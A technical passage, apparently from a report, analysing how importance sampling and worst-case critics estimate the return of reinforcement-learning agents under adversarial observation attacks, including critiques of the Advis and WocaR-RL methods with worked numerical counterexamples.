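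Precup and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 non-terminal states and two actions per state. The target policy chose the first action 80 per cent of the time. One behaviour policy chose it 50 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The same calculation gives mean squared weights per step of 1.36 for the first behaviour policy and 3.25 for the second. Over 1,000 trajectories, the ordinary estimator improved slowly and had high variance, while the weighted one did much better. The per-decision estimator was relatively efficient in the long run with the first behaviour policy but slow with the second. The weighted per-decision estimator did fairly poorly with both, which surprised Precup and colleagues. Its poor results may be due to the single division in their version of the estimator.

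### Small shifts in many dimensions

When an agent draws its actions from a normal distribution, even a slight attack changes the weight of every action. Suppose that one dimension of the action has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that an attack shifts the mean by $\delta$. Let $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$, which has a standard normal distribution in the log. The ratio of the two densities is

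$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}z - \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a standard normal $z$, the expected value of $e^{cz}$ is $e^{c^2/2}$. Squaring $w$ and setting $c = 2\delta/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{2\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the noise is independent across dimensions and steps, the exponents add up. With the same shifts at each of $T$ steps,

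$$\mathbb{E}[W_{T-1}^2] = \exp\!\left(T\sum_j \frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

If an attack on a robot with six motors shifts each motor's mean by a twentieth of its standard deviation, the shift would be almost impossible to notice in a single action. But over a trajectory of 1,000 steps, the exponent is $1{,}000 \times 6 \times 0.05^2 = 15$, and $e^{15}$ is about 3 million, so it would take about 3 million ordinary trajectories to match the information in one recorded under attack. Andam and colleagues train an agent for 2 million steps, which would make up only 2,000 trajectories of this length.

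The large variance would also be hard to detect from a dataset of 2,000 trajectories. The logarithm of the weight has a mean of −7.5 and a variance of 15, so the median weight is about 0.0006. Half of the expected weight comes from trajectories with weights above about 1,800, which make up only about 5 in 100,000 trajectories. There is a 90 per cent chance that the dataset contains none of them. If rewards are positive, the ordinary estimate will then usually be far too low, and on rare occasions far too high. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) likewise attributes the large variance of importance sampling to rare events.

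Analysts often estimate the effective sample size from the log as $(\sum_i W^{(i)})^2/\sum_i (W^{(i)})^2$. This estimate cannot fall below 1. For the robot, the effective sample size computed from the true mean squared weight is 0.0006, so the estimate from the log would be at least 1,600 times too high.

### Capping and shortening the product

The simplest remedy is truncation, which caps large weights. Capping the weight of each ten-step trajectory on the verge road at 10 reduces the standard error of the ordinary estimate from 1,000 trajectories from 0.78 to 0.30, but it also lowers the expected value from 7 to 5.86. The cap lowers the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) for logs of up to about 390 trajectories and raises it for longer logs, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias. The direction of the bias depends on the rewards. If they were all penalties,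 the cap would make the attacked return look better than it is. Andam and colleagues truncate the weights of their per-decision estimator for numerical stability.

They also compute the estimates over short windows of consecutive steps. In the robot example, a window of 100 steps has a mean squared weight of only about 4.5, so 1,000 windows give an effective sample size of about 220. But if the weights start again from 1 in each window, the estimate assumes that the attacked agent enters the window in the same states as the unattacked agent. This is true on the verge road but not beside the ditch, where most attacked cars would have left the road before the later windows begin. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true worst-case return beside the ditch is 1.89, but the expected estimate is 2.13 with windows of ten steps, 2.62 with five steps and 3.68 with a single step. The single-step figure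 is the value when the attacker strikes only once, so very short windows miss the long-term damage that the method is meant to capture. Andam and colleagues propose starting each window with the weight accumulated in the previous one, which accounts for the earlier steps but brings back the long product.

As a third measure, their method raises the attack budget gradually from zero, reaching its full size after 75 per cent of the training steps. The exponent in the Gaussian formula grows with the square of the shift, so halving the robot's shifts lowers the exponent from 15 to 3.75 and the mean squared weight from 3 million to about 43. Andam and colleagues expect the policy to become less sensitive to attacks as it trains, so that the shifts are smaller by the time the budget reaches its full size. Until then, the estimates are for a weaker attacker than the one the designer has in mind.

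Discounting helps the per-decision estimator, because the rewards with the longest products of weights are also discounted the most. The variance stays bounded if $\gamma^2$ times the mean squared weight per step is below 1. For the robot with a discount factor of 0.99, this number is $0.9801 \times 1.015$, or about 0.995. If the robot earns 1 at every step, its discounted return is 100 with or without an attack, and the standard error from 1,000 trajectories is about 5. This is usable, while the ordinary estimator would be unusable. On the verge road with a discount factor of 0.9, the number is 1.17, and the variance keeps growing.

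A discounted estimate, however, gives little weight to what happens late in a trajectory. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the last of 1,000 rewards to about 0.004 per cent of its size. Andam and colleagues therefore make the discount optional.

### Adding a value function

Doubly robust estimators combine importance weights with a learned value function. The standard form, from Jiang and Li, is

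$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,W_t\big(r_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

where every quantity inside the outer brackets comes from trajectory $i$. The function $\hat Q$ is an estimate of the action values under attack, and $\hat V$ is its average over the attacked policy's actions. $\hat V(s_0)$ is a first guess at the return. The terms in the inner brackets measure how far $\hat Q$ was off at each recorded step, and their weighted sum corrects the guess.

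If $\hat Q$ is exact and the environment is deterministic, every correction is zero and large weights add no variance. The estimate is unbiased even when $\hat Q$ is wrong, provided that the weights are correct and $\hat Q$ is fitted on separate data.

Even a poor value function can greatly reduce the variance. Suppose the analyst of the verge road uses the nominal action values, which ignore all attacks after the current step. The first guess is then 8.8 instead of 7. The correction terms sum to −1.8 on average, which brings the expected estimate back to 7. The standard error from 1,000 trajectories is 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the per-decision estimator, so the variance is about 90 per cent lower.

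Randomness in the environment reduces this benefit, as Jiang and Li's variance bound implies. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) found in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that, with little data, value functions alone often gave better estimates than the doubly robust estimators built on them. Doubly robust estimation also requires learning an extra function, which Andam and colleagues set out to avoid.

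Thomas and Brunskill developed two extensions in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The weighted doubly robust estimator normalises the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces a small bias. MAGIC blends this estimator with the prediction of a learned model of the environment and chooses the blend that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error. Thomas and Brunskill report that MAGIC performed best overall in their simulations. The user has to choose which partial trajectory lengths enter the blend. Voloshin and colleagues found that MAGIC's results depend heavily on the underlying value function.

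### Weighting states instead of histories

When different histories lead to the same state, a ratio of visits can replace the product of weights, as in Jiang and Li's second bound. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds an estimator on this idea. As Voloshin and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how often the target policy visits a state relative to the behaviour policy. This ratio replaces every factor in the product except the last, which corrects for the action taken in that state.

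On the verge road the ratio of visits is always 1, so only the single-step weights remain. The standard error from 1,000 trajectories is then 0.02, one ninth that of the weighted per-decision estimator, and it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. On the road beside the ditch, using the ratio of visits makes no difference. A car can still be on that road after $t$ steps only if it has steered every time, so the ratio is $(7/9)^t$, the same as the product of the single-step weights.

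The analyst has to estimate the ratio, and any error in that estimate carries over to the result. The method of Liu and colleagues compares states with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. Voloshin and colleagues found it hard to choose a good kernel when the states were images. The ratio also depends on the target policy, so a search over many attackers would need a new ratio for each one. This remedy also requires the Markov property, and Chandak and colleagues say that exponential growth in the variance may be unavoidable without it.

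### A comparison of 33 methods

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments, ranging from small graphs with a few states to an Atari driving game. Horizons ran from 2 to 1,000 steps. They varied the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the behaviour and target policies. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and compared the estimates with the average return from 10,000 runs of the target policy.

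Voloshin and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. Among other measures, they counted how often each method came within 10 per cent of the best result. MAGIC did so in 30.0 per cent of cases when it used fitted Q evaluation, which learns the target policy's action values by repeated regression on recorded transitions. The figure was 23.7 per cent for fitted Q evaluation alone and 19.0 per cent for the method of Liu and colleagues. The weighted per-decision estimator tended to be the best of the four pure importance-sampling methods, but it came that close in only 4.7 per cent of cases. Voloshin and colleagues recommend it for short horizons and policies that differ only mildly.

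They also tested whether a long horizon is the main cause of error. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they either lengthened the horizon or made the policies differ more. They sized the changes so that the largest possible ratio of action probabilities, raised to the power of the horizon, was the same in both cases. The longer horizon made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while the greater policy difference made them 100 times less accurate. This suggests that the size of the attack's effect on the policy deserves at least as much attention as the length of the trajectory. The result is consistent with the Gaussian formula, in which doubling the horizon doubles the exponent but doubling the shift quadruples it.

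Methods without importance weights also did poorly over a long horizon. In the Atari game, with 1,000 steps per trajectory, none of the value-function methods was convincingly better than averaging the recorded returns. For an agent under attack, that average is the nominal return, which contains no information about the attack.

The study covers only finite sets of actions, whereas most tests of robust training use robots with continuous actions. Voloshin and colleagues say that most of the importance-sampling and doubly robust methods would not work with continuous actions without modification. Andam and colleagues provide some evidence for continuous actions, but it is indirect because they compared trained agents and did not measure how accurate the estimates were. They trained agents with three of the estimators and then attacked the agents. The two weighted versions generally led to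 better worst-case returns than the per-decision version, and the weighted per-decision version gave the most consistent results.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

The worst-case return is a minimum over attackers, and taking the minimum of noisy estimates adds a bias of its own. Suppose that $X_j$ is an unbiased estimate of the return $v_j$ under attacker $j$. The lowest estimate is never above $X_j$, so its expected value is never above $v_j$. This holds for every attacker, and therefore

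$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j X_j\big] \le \min_j v_j.$$

The two sides are equal only if the most harmful attacker always has the lowest estimate. Otherwise, noise sometimes gives another attacker a lower estimate, and the minimum is too low on average.

For example, suppose 100 attackers each lower the return on the verge road to exactly 7, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard errors below zero. The apparent worst case is then about 6.5 with the weighted per-decision estimator, whose standard error is 0.21, and about 5.0 with the ordinary estimator, whose standard error is 0.78. With 1,000 attackers, the lowest error is on average 3.2 standard errors below zero, so the precision of the estimates matters much more than the number of attackers. Estimates from the same log share some of their errors, which makes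 the bias smaller than these figures suggest.

The bias can compound when an algorithm takes a minimum at every step. A worst-case critic does this because it learns the value of a state from the lowest estimated value among the reachable actions in the next state. If each minimum is 0.1 too low and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors add up to 9.9. Andam and colleagues' implementation of a method by Liang and colleagues uses one network to choose the action with the lowest value and a second to evaluate that action. If the two networks had independent errors, the second would not tend to underestimate an action that the first underestimated by chance. But the second network is an older copy of the first, so it probably shares many of its errors.

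Underestimating the worst case can be a problem even for safety purposes, because the size of the bias varies between agents. Suppose two agents both have a true worst-case return of 7, but one has standard errors of 0.2 and the other 0.8. After a search over 100 attackers, the first appears to have a worst case of 6.5 and the second 5.0. A designer who chose between them on this basis would be selecting for precise estimates, not robustness. Similarly, a training algorithm that maximises the estimated minimum can raise it by reducing the noise, without making the agent more robust.

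## Reweighting trajectories towards an attacked policy

The numerator of an importance weight is the probability of the recorded action under attack, which depends on the false observation the attacker would have shown. Searching for the most harmful observation at every step takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues' method, Adversarial Importance Sampling (Advis), avoids this search by computing a pessimistic probability for each recorded action directly from the agent's network. It then multiplies the resulting ratios along the trajectory and reweights the recorded returns.

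### From output bounds to weights

For continuous actions, the network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$ of a normal distribution, whose covariance $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the same in every state. An attack on the observation therefore changes only the mean. Advis uses convex relaxation to compute a lower bound $\underline\mu$ and an upper bound $\overline\mu$ on each coordinate of the mean that hold for every observation within the attack budget.

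The simplest kind of convex relaxation is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input with an interval that extends $\varepsilon$ to either side and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. Every output the attacker can cause lies inside the final intervals, but these can be much too wide because the calculation treats intermediate values as if they varied independently. For example, suppose one layer makes two copies of a sensor reading and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but the computed bounds are $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$.

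The next step turns these bounds into probabilities, using a formula from RADIAL, the robust training method of Oikarinen and colleagues. The formula gives an action the lowest probability density that the bounds allow if its estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ is positive, and the highest density otherwise:

$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathcal N(a_t;\ \mu^{\text{far}},\ \Sigma) & \text{if } \hat A_t > 0,\\ \mathcal N(a_t;\ \mu^{\text{near}},\ \Sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

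Here $\mu^{\text{far}}$ is the point within the bounds that lies farthest from the recorded action, and $\mu^{\text{near}}$ is the closest one. In each coordinate, the far point is whichever bound is farther from the action. The near point is the action itself if it lies between the bounds, and otherwise the closer bound.

Suppose a Gaussian policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an attacker can move the mean anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the logged action is 1. If the action's advantage is positive, the attacker moves the mean to −0.5, as far from the action as possible, and the action's density falls to 0.54 times its nominal value. If the advantage is negative, the attacker moves the mean to 0.5, as close to the action as possible, and the density rises to 1.45 times its nominal value.

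Advis then multiplies these ratios along the trajectory,

$$W_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)},$$

and uses the product in the per-decision and weighted estimators. During PPO's first pass over a batch, the current parameters $\theta$ are those that collected the data. Every favourable action then has a ratio below 1, and every unfavourable action has a ratio of at least 1. In later passes, the ratio also includes the effect of the updates made since the data were collected.

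For a finite set of actions, Oikarinen and colleagues bound the score that the network gives each action before converting scores to probabilities. They calculate an action's highest probability by combining its highest score with the lowest scores of all the others. With only two actions and exact bounds, this gives the probabilities that the worst attacker would cause. For the car on the road, these are 0.7 for steering and 0.3 for drifting, so the estimate has the correct expected value, 1.89.

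### Windows, clipping and undiscounted rewards

PPO usually collects a fixed number of steps before updating the policy, whereas Advis collects whole episodes and trains on windows of consecutive steps from them. If a window starts with the weight accumulated in the previous one, the training program treats that starting weight as a constant, so only the probabilities inside the window contribute to the gradient.

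The program works with the logarithm of the weight, which turns the product into a sum. For the two per-decision estimators, it can clip this sum to a fixed range before taking the exponential. For the ordinary weighted estimator, it subtracts the largest log-weight from all the log-weights before taking exponentials (the log-sum-exp trick), which prevents overflow and leaves the normalised weights unchanged.

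Clipping changes the estimate, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier example, an attack shifts the mean for each of a robot's six motors by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Over 1,000 steps, the log-weights have a mean of −7.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.9. Clipping them at −2 and 2 would give the same weight to the roughly 92 per cent of trajectories with log-weights below −2. A weighted average would then lie much closer to the nominal return than it would without clipping.

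When Andam and colleagues tuned Advis, they tried it with and without discounting. For the undiscounted version, they also tried computing the weights over the full trajectory.

### Do the probabilities sum to one?

Andam and colleagues say that the method yields "unbiased (or consistent) estimators of the worst-case performance", but in their detailed description they say that the formula approximates the worst-case action probabilities. The three checks below are this report's own analysis. They apply the published formulas to small invented cases and assume unlimited data, so any error comes from the formulas rather than chance.

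Owen (2018) states in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on importance sampling, that the plain form of the method requires normalised probabilities, meaning that the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. The formula from RADIAL computes each action's density separately and does not ensure that the densities add up to 1.

When the distribution has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and mean bounds of ±0.5, and positive actions are favourable, those actions get the density of a normal distribution centred on −0.5, for a total of 0.309. Actions below −0.5 also get the density of this shifted distribution, for a total of 0.5. Each action between −0.5 and 0 gets the peak density, 0.399, which adds 0.199. The sum is 1.008.

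An excess of 0.8 per cent is negligible for one step, but the weights multiply. QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process*, an online lecture, explains that a product of genuine probability ratios has a mean of exactly 1 however many factors it has. With this excess, the mean is 1.08 after 10 steps and about 2,900 after 1,000. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step whatever it does, so no attack can lower its return, and its advantage estimates are pure noise. The total is again 1.008, because half of the actions count as favourable by chance. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's worst-case return is 1,000, but the expected per-decision estimate is about 367,000.

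More motors make the problem worse. In one dimension with bounds of ±0.5, the lowest densities of all actions add up to 0.617 and the highest to 1.399. If, of any two actions at opposite points around the mean, one is favourable and the other is not, then the total is the average of these two numbers, 1.008. With $d$ independent dimensions, it is

$$\tfrac12\big(0.617^d + 1.399^d\big),$$

which is about 3.8 for six motors. Even if each mean can move by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, the total for six motors is 1.024. Over 1,000 steps, this compounds to about 19 billion.

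The two weighted estimators use self-normalised weights, which remove any scaling error that all trajectories share. Owen shows that an unknown constant cancels when it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For the agent that earns 1 at every step, the weighted per-decision estimate is exactly 1,000.

However, the total does not cancel when it differs between states. Suppose the car starts on one of two roads with equal probability. On the first road, an action is favourable only if it is more than half a standard deviation above the mean, and the total is 1.058. On the second, an action is favourable unless it is more than half a standard deviation below the mean, and the total is 0.958. An attacker can't change which road the car starts on, but the weighted estimator gives the first road 73 per cent of the weight after 10 steps and the second road almost none after 100. The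 second road resembles one beside a ditch, where most actions are slightly better than average and a few are disastrous. The weighted estimate would therefore tend to leave out the more dangerous road.

Owen notes that normalising also requires the data to include everything the target policy might do, even where the payoff is zero. The driver in the earlier example always steers when the observations are true but would steer with probability 0.7 under attack. All trajectories in this driver's log have the same weight, so the weighted estimate is the nominal return of 10, even if there is a ditch beside the road.

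### Different actions may need different false observations

In Zhang and colleagues' recursion, a single false observation determines the probabilities of all actions in a state. The RADIAL formula picks the worst mean for each action separately, so these means may require different observations that the attacker cannot show at the same time.

This happens in the example where steering is a continuous number and the car stays on the road if this number is above zero. When the observation is true, the mean is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and the most damaging attack lowers it to 0.52. Suppose that an attack can also raise the mean by the same amount, to 2.04. All numbers above zero keep the car on the road equally well, so they have the same positive advantage. The attacker must lower the mean to make a high number such as 2.5 less likely and raise it to make a low number such as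 0.5 less likely, but the formula assumes that the attacker does both at once.

As a result, the actions that keep the car on the road have a total probability of 0.43, although no real attack can lower that total below 0.70. The per-decision estimate of the return is about 0.70, but the true worst-case return is 1.89.

With several motors, the formula can also combine means that no single observation would produce, because convex relaxation gives a separate range for each motor. Suppose that a false reading of the robot's tilt always raises the mean of the left motor when it lowers the mean of the right, so no observation raises both. The formula can still combine the highest value for each. Each range may also be wider than the attacker can achieve. Both errors make the probability of each favourable action too low and that of each unfavourable action too high.

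Oikarinen and colleagues could accept these errors because they used the formula for a different purpose, which was to find an upper bound on PPO's loss under any allowed attack. That loss has a term for each recorded action, containing the action's probability ratio and advantage. Bounding each term bounds the sum, even if no single observation achieves all the bounds at once. The bound also holds if the probabilities don't add up to 1. However, it applies only to single steps, not to products of ratios over a trajectory.

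### The nominal advantage can have the wrong sign

The advantage PPO computes measures how good an action is if no attacks follow. An attacker who strikes at every step needs to know how good the action is if the attacks continue, and these two measures can rank actions in opposite orders.

Suppose an agent chooses between a narrow bridge and a wide one, each with probability 0.5. The narrow bridge is worth 10 if the agent crosses without being attacked and 0 if it is attacked. The wide bridge is worth 8 without an attack and 7 with one. The nominal value is 9, so the narrow bridge has an advantage of +1 and the wide bridge has an advantage of −1.

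Suppose that a false observation can change the probability of choosing the narrow bridge to anything between 0.3 and 0.7. The formula lowers the probability of the action with the positive advantage, so it assigns probability 0.3 to the narrow bridge and 0.7 to the wide one. Even if the weights for all later steps are correct, the estimated return is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 7 = 4.9$. The worst attacker would instead send the agent to the narrow bridge with probability 0.7, for a return of $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 7 = 2.1$. The estimate is even higher than 3.5, the return if the attacker attacked only the crossing.

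The probabilities in this example add up to 1, and a single observation can produce them. The error comes entirely from the sign of the advantage. It affects decisions where the best choice without an attack leads to a state in which an attacker can do great harm, and a long-term estimate should get these decisions right.

The greedy worst-case reward that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed also relies on nominal rankings. They compared it with an exhaustive search over all reachable action sequences in the Atari game Freeway, where the task was to earn a first reward within 80 frames. At three attack budgets, the two methods agreed on every episode. At two others, the methods agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy method overestimated the worst-case reward on the remaining 3. This suggests that nominal rankings are often good enough, at least over short horizons in a simple game.

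Chance can also give the estimated advantage the wrong sign. PPO estimates advantages from the rewards that followed each action, which depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent takes one action that has no effect, then receives a reward of 0 or 2 depending on a fair coin toss. Its expected return is 1, and an attacker who changes only its observations cannot alter that. But the action appears to have an advantage of +1 when the reward is 2, so it gets a low weight, and it gets a high weight when the reward is 0. With mean bounds of ±0.5, this lowers the estimate to 0.62. A learned value function reduces this effect to the extent that the advantage estimate relies on its predictions instead of the recorded rewards.

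### Neither a lower bound nor an upper bound

Some of the estimates in these examples are too high and others are too low. The table lists the value each estimator converges to as the log grows. Where steering is a number, we assume that each trajectory's weight stops changing once the car is in the ditch.

| Example | True worst-case return | Per-decision | Weighted per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
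| Road with two actions | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Steering as a number | 1.89 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Two bridges | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 367,000 | 1,000 |

The Advis estimate is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound on the worst-case return. Importance sampling is sound for a proper policy that does not depend on the data, but here it estimates the return of the constructed policy, which may not be the policy that results from the worst attack.

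The construction would give a lower bound under two conditions: the constructed probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, and the signs must come from the advantages under attack. Let $V^*(s)$ be the worst-case value, $Q^*(s,a)$ the action value when all later steps are attacked, and $A^* = Q^* - V^*$. By the definition of the worst case, no allowed observation $\hat s$ can make the average advantage negative:

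$$\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,A^*(s,a) \ge 0,$$

with equality for the most harmful observation. If the sign of $A^*$ decides whether an action gets its lowest or highest probability, then each term $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s)\,A^*(s,a)$ is at most as large as the corresponding term for any allowed observation. The sum over actions is therefore zero or less. An agent that followed the constructed probabilities would do no better at any step, on average, than it would under the worst attacker, so its return could not exceed the worst-case return. Loose bounds and incompatible observations would only lower the estimate further.

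Dividing the probabilities in each state by their total would meet the first condition, but it would also raise some of them above the minimum that the argument relies on. The second condition requires action values under attack, which are at least as hard to estimate as the worst-case return itself.

Andam and colleagues observe that the estimate sometimes exceeds the agent's return without an attack, and they attribute this to exploration early in training. The true worst-case return can never exceed the return without an attack, because the attacker can always leave the observations unchanged. Such estimates could result from noise in a small sample, but they could also result from probabilities that add up to more than 1, an error that more data would not remove.

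### Which estimator trained the most robust agents

The agents that Andam and colleagues trained with the two weighted estimators generally withstood attacks better than those trained with the per-decision estimator. The difference was clearest in averages over only the strongest attackers.

This ranking has at least two possible explanations. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variance and removes the part of the scale error common to all trajectories. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. The program also stabilises the ordinary weighted estimator differently from the others, so the experiment compares each estimator together with its numerical safeguard.

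The ranking also does not show which estimator is the most accurate, because a biased estimate can still be a useful training signal if it rewards changes that make the agent more robust. For the driver whose steering is a number, an estimate of 0.70 is far too low, but the driver could raise it by reacting less to false observations, which would also raise the true worst-case return. In the bridge example, the estimate could mislead training. If the agent chose the narrow bridge more often and an attack could still shift the probability by 0.2, the estimate and the true worst-case return would both fall. But if the agent became easier to push away from the narrow bridge, the estimate would rise without any improvement in the true worst-case return.

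Andam and colleagues used their trained attackers to rank the agents, not to check the estimates. A direct test of accuracy would estimate a finished agent's worst-case return from its own undisturbed trajectories and compare the result with the lowest return that many trained attackers could force on it. An estimate well above the lowest return found would clearly be too high, but one below it would be harder to judge because a stronger attacker might exist.

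## Learning a worst-case value function from stored transitions

An estimator that reweights trajectories must multiply one ratio per step. A value function avoids this product because it can learn from single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Liang and colleagues use such transitions to train a worst-case critic, a network that predicts the return from a given state and action when the agent is attacked at every later step. The critic is central to their training method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), and needs no environment steps beyond those used to train the agent.

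### The worst-attack Bellman operator

An ordinary critic learns from a one-step target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the action the policy would take next. Liang and colleagues replace that next action with the most harmful reachable one. They consider a policy that always takes the same action $\pi(s)$ when it observes $s$. Its reachable actions in state $s$ are

$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(\hat s) : \hat s \in B(s)\}.$$

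The worst-attack Bellman operator turns any guess $Q$ at the action values into a new guess:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a) = \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The attacker affects only the actions that follow the first action $a$. The worst-case value of a state is the minimum of $Q(s,a)$ over the reachable actions in that state.

A recorded transition is useful whichever policy produced it, because the reward and the next state depend only on $s$ and $a$. The current policy affects the critic's update only through the set of reachable actions in $s'$, which the training program can compute from the network. Training the critic therefore requires neither importance weights nor the probabilities of the recorded actions, and it can use transitions collected by much older versions of the agent. The Atari version of WocaR-RL does this with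 a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the program draws random batches. The PPO version trains the critic only on the latest batch of trajectories.

For a recorded transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, the target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

or just $r_t$ if the episode ends there. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the critic's predictions and these targets. A single recorded next state per transition is enough. The attacker chooses a false observation after the next state has occurred, so the minimum applies to each next state separately, and the regression then averages over next states as the operator requires.

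Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the same answer from any starting guess because the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ for every state and action. Then their minimums over the same set of actions also differ by at most $d$, since the action with the lowest value in one guess has a value at most $d$ higher in the other. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting reduces it to at most $\gamma d$. Liang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the policy's worst-case action value is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged.

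The exact set of reachable actions is hard to compute for a neural network. Convex relaxation gives a larger set that is certain to contain it, so the minimum over the larger set is no higher than the minimum over the exact set. If a recursion using the larger set and one using the exact set start from the same guess, the first produces values no higher than the second after one update. Lower values in the next state cannot raise the next target, so the same holds after every later update. The limit of the recursion using the larger set is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case return.

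A learned attacker gives an upper bound, so in principle the two methods together bracket the true value.

The lower bound can still be far below the true worst-case return. Without exploration noise, the driver whose steering is a number has a worst-case return of 10, because no attack can push the number below 0.52 and the ditch begins at zero. If the relaxation gives a lower limit of −0.05 for that number, the set contains actions that put the car in the ditch, and the estimate falls to 0. This bound is valid, but it doesn't distinguish this driver from one the attacker could actually send into the ditch.

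### Finding the lowest value within reach

When an agent has a short list of actions, its network scores each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. WocaR-RL computes an upper and a lower bound on every score over all observations within the budget. It keeps an action if its upper bound exceeds the lower bounds of all the others.

For example, suppose the score for driving straight can lie between 1.6 and 2.4, the score for turning left between 1.2 and 1.8, and the score for turning right between 0.5 and 1.3. Turning left stays in the set because its highest score, 1.8, is above the lowest score for driving straight, 1.6. Turning right drops out because its highest score, 1.3, is below 1.6. The program then looks up the critic's values for the two remaining actions and takes the lower one. The set may still be too large, because if an attack always raises or lowers the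 scores for left and straight together, the agent might never turn left.

For continuous actions, the agent takes the mean of its normal distribution during testing. The program bounds each coordinate of this mean, which gives a box of possible actions, and searches the box for the action with the lowest critic value. Liang and colleagues search with 50 steps of gradient descent, which takes about 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 transitions and accounts for 18 per cent of total training time. They say the search is usually easy because the box is small.

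Either part of this calculation can break the guarantee of a lower bound. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is higher than the critic's lowest value in the box, which makes the target too high for that critic. The bounds may also be too narrow. Liang and colleagues' algorithm for PPO computes them by interval bound propagation, but according to their experimental settings, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the policy network. PGD moves an observation step by step in the direction that changes the output most, while keeping it within the budget. It finds only outputs that observations within the budget actually produce, and it may miss the most extreme ones.

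An attack that alters the agent's actions directly would be simpler to handle because the attack budget would define the reachable set. Liang and colleagues point out that no network bounds would be necessary in that case.

### Ten updates on the road beside the ditch

The driver in the original road example chooses at random. An attacker can lower the probability of steering from 0.9 to 0.7 but cannot decide whether the car steers on a particular step. For a random policy like this, the minimum has to cover the action distributions that the attacker can cause:

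$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat s \in B(s')} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,Q(s',a).$$

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) defines its worst-case operator for state values in this form and proves that the operator is a contraction. Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved that the operator for the best attacker against a fixed policy is also a contraction.

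On the road, drifting always has an action value of 0. Steering earns 1 and leaves the car on the road, where it steers again with probability 0.7 under the worst observation. Each update therefore replaces $Q(\text{steer})$ with $1 + 0.9 \times 0.7\,Q(\text{steer})$, and the value of the road is 0.7 times the new $Q(\text{steer})$.

| Updates | Action value of steering | Worst-case value of the road |
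|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 1.87 |
| Limit | 2.70 | 1.89 |

Each update multiplies the error by 0.63, which is below the guaranteed maximum of 0.9 because 30 per cent of the attacked cars leave the road at every step, after which there is no further value to predict.

The value of the road falls from 1.89 to 0 if the program changes the minimum slightly and treats every action with positive probability as reachable. Drifting has positive probability, so the minimum in the next state is always 0, and the action value of steering stays at 1 after the first update. The driver drifts 10 per cent of the time even without an attack, so the road also gets a value of 0 when the attack budget is zero. Its nominal value is 4.74. This operator in effect lets the attacker choose the driver's random actions as well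 as the driver's observations.

The mistake would be even worse with normally distributed actions, because every action has a positive density. The minimum would cover all possible actions in every state, whatever the agent had learned, so every such agent in the same environment would get the same estimate.

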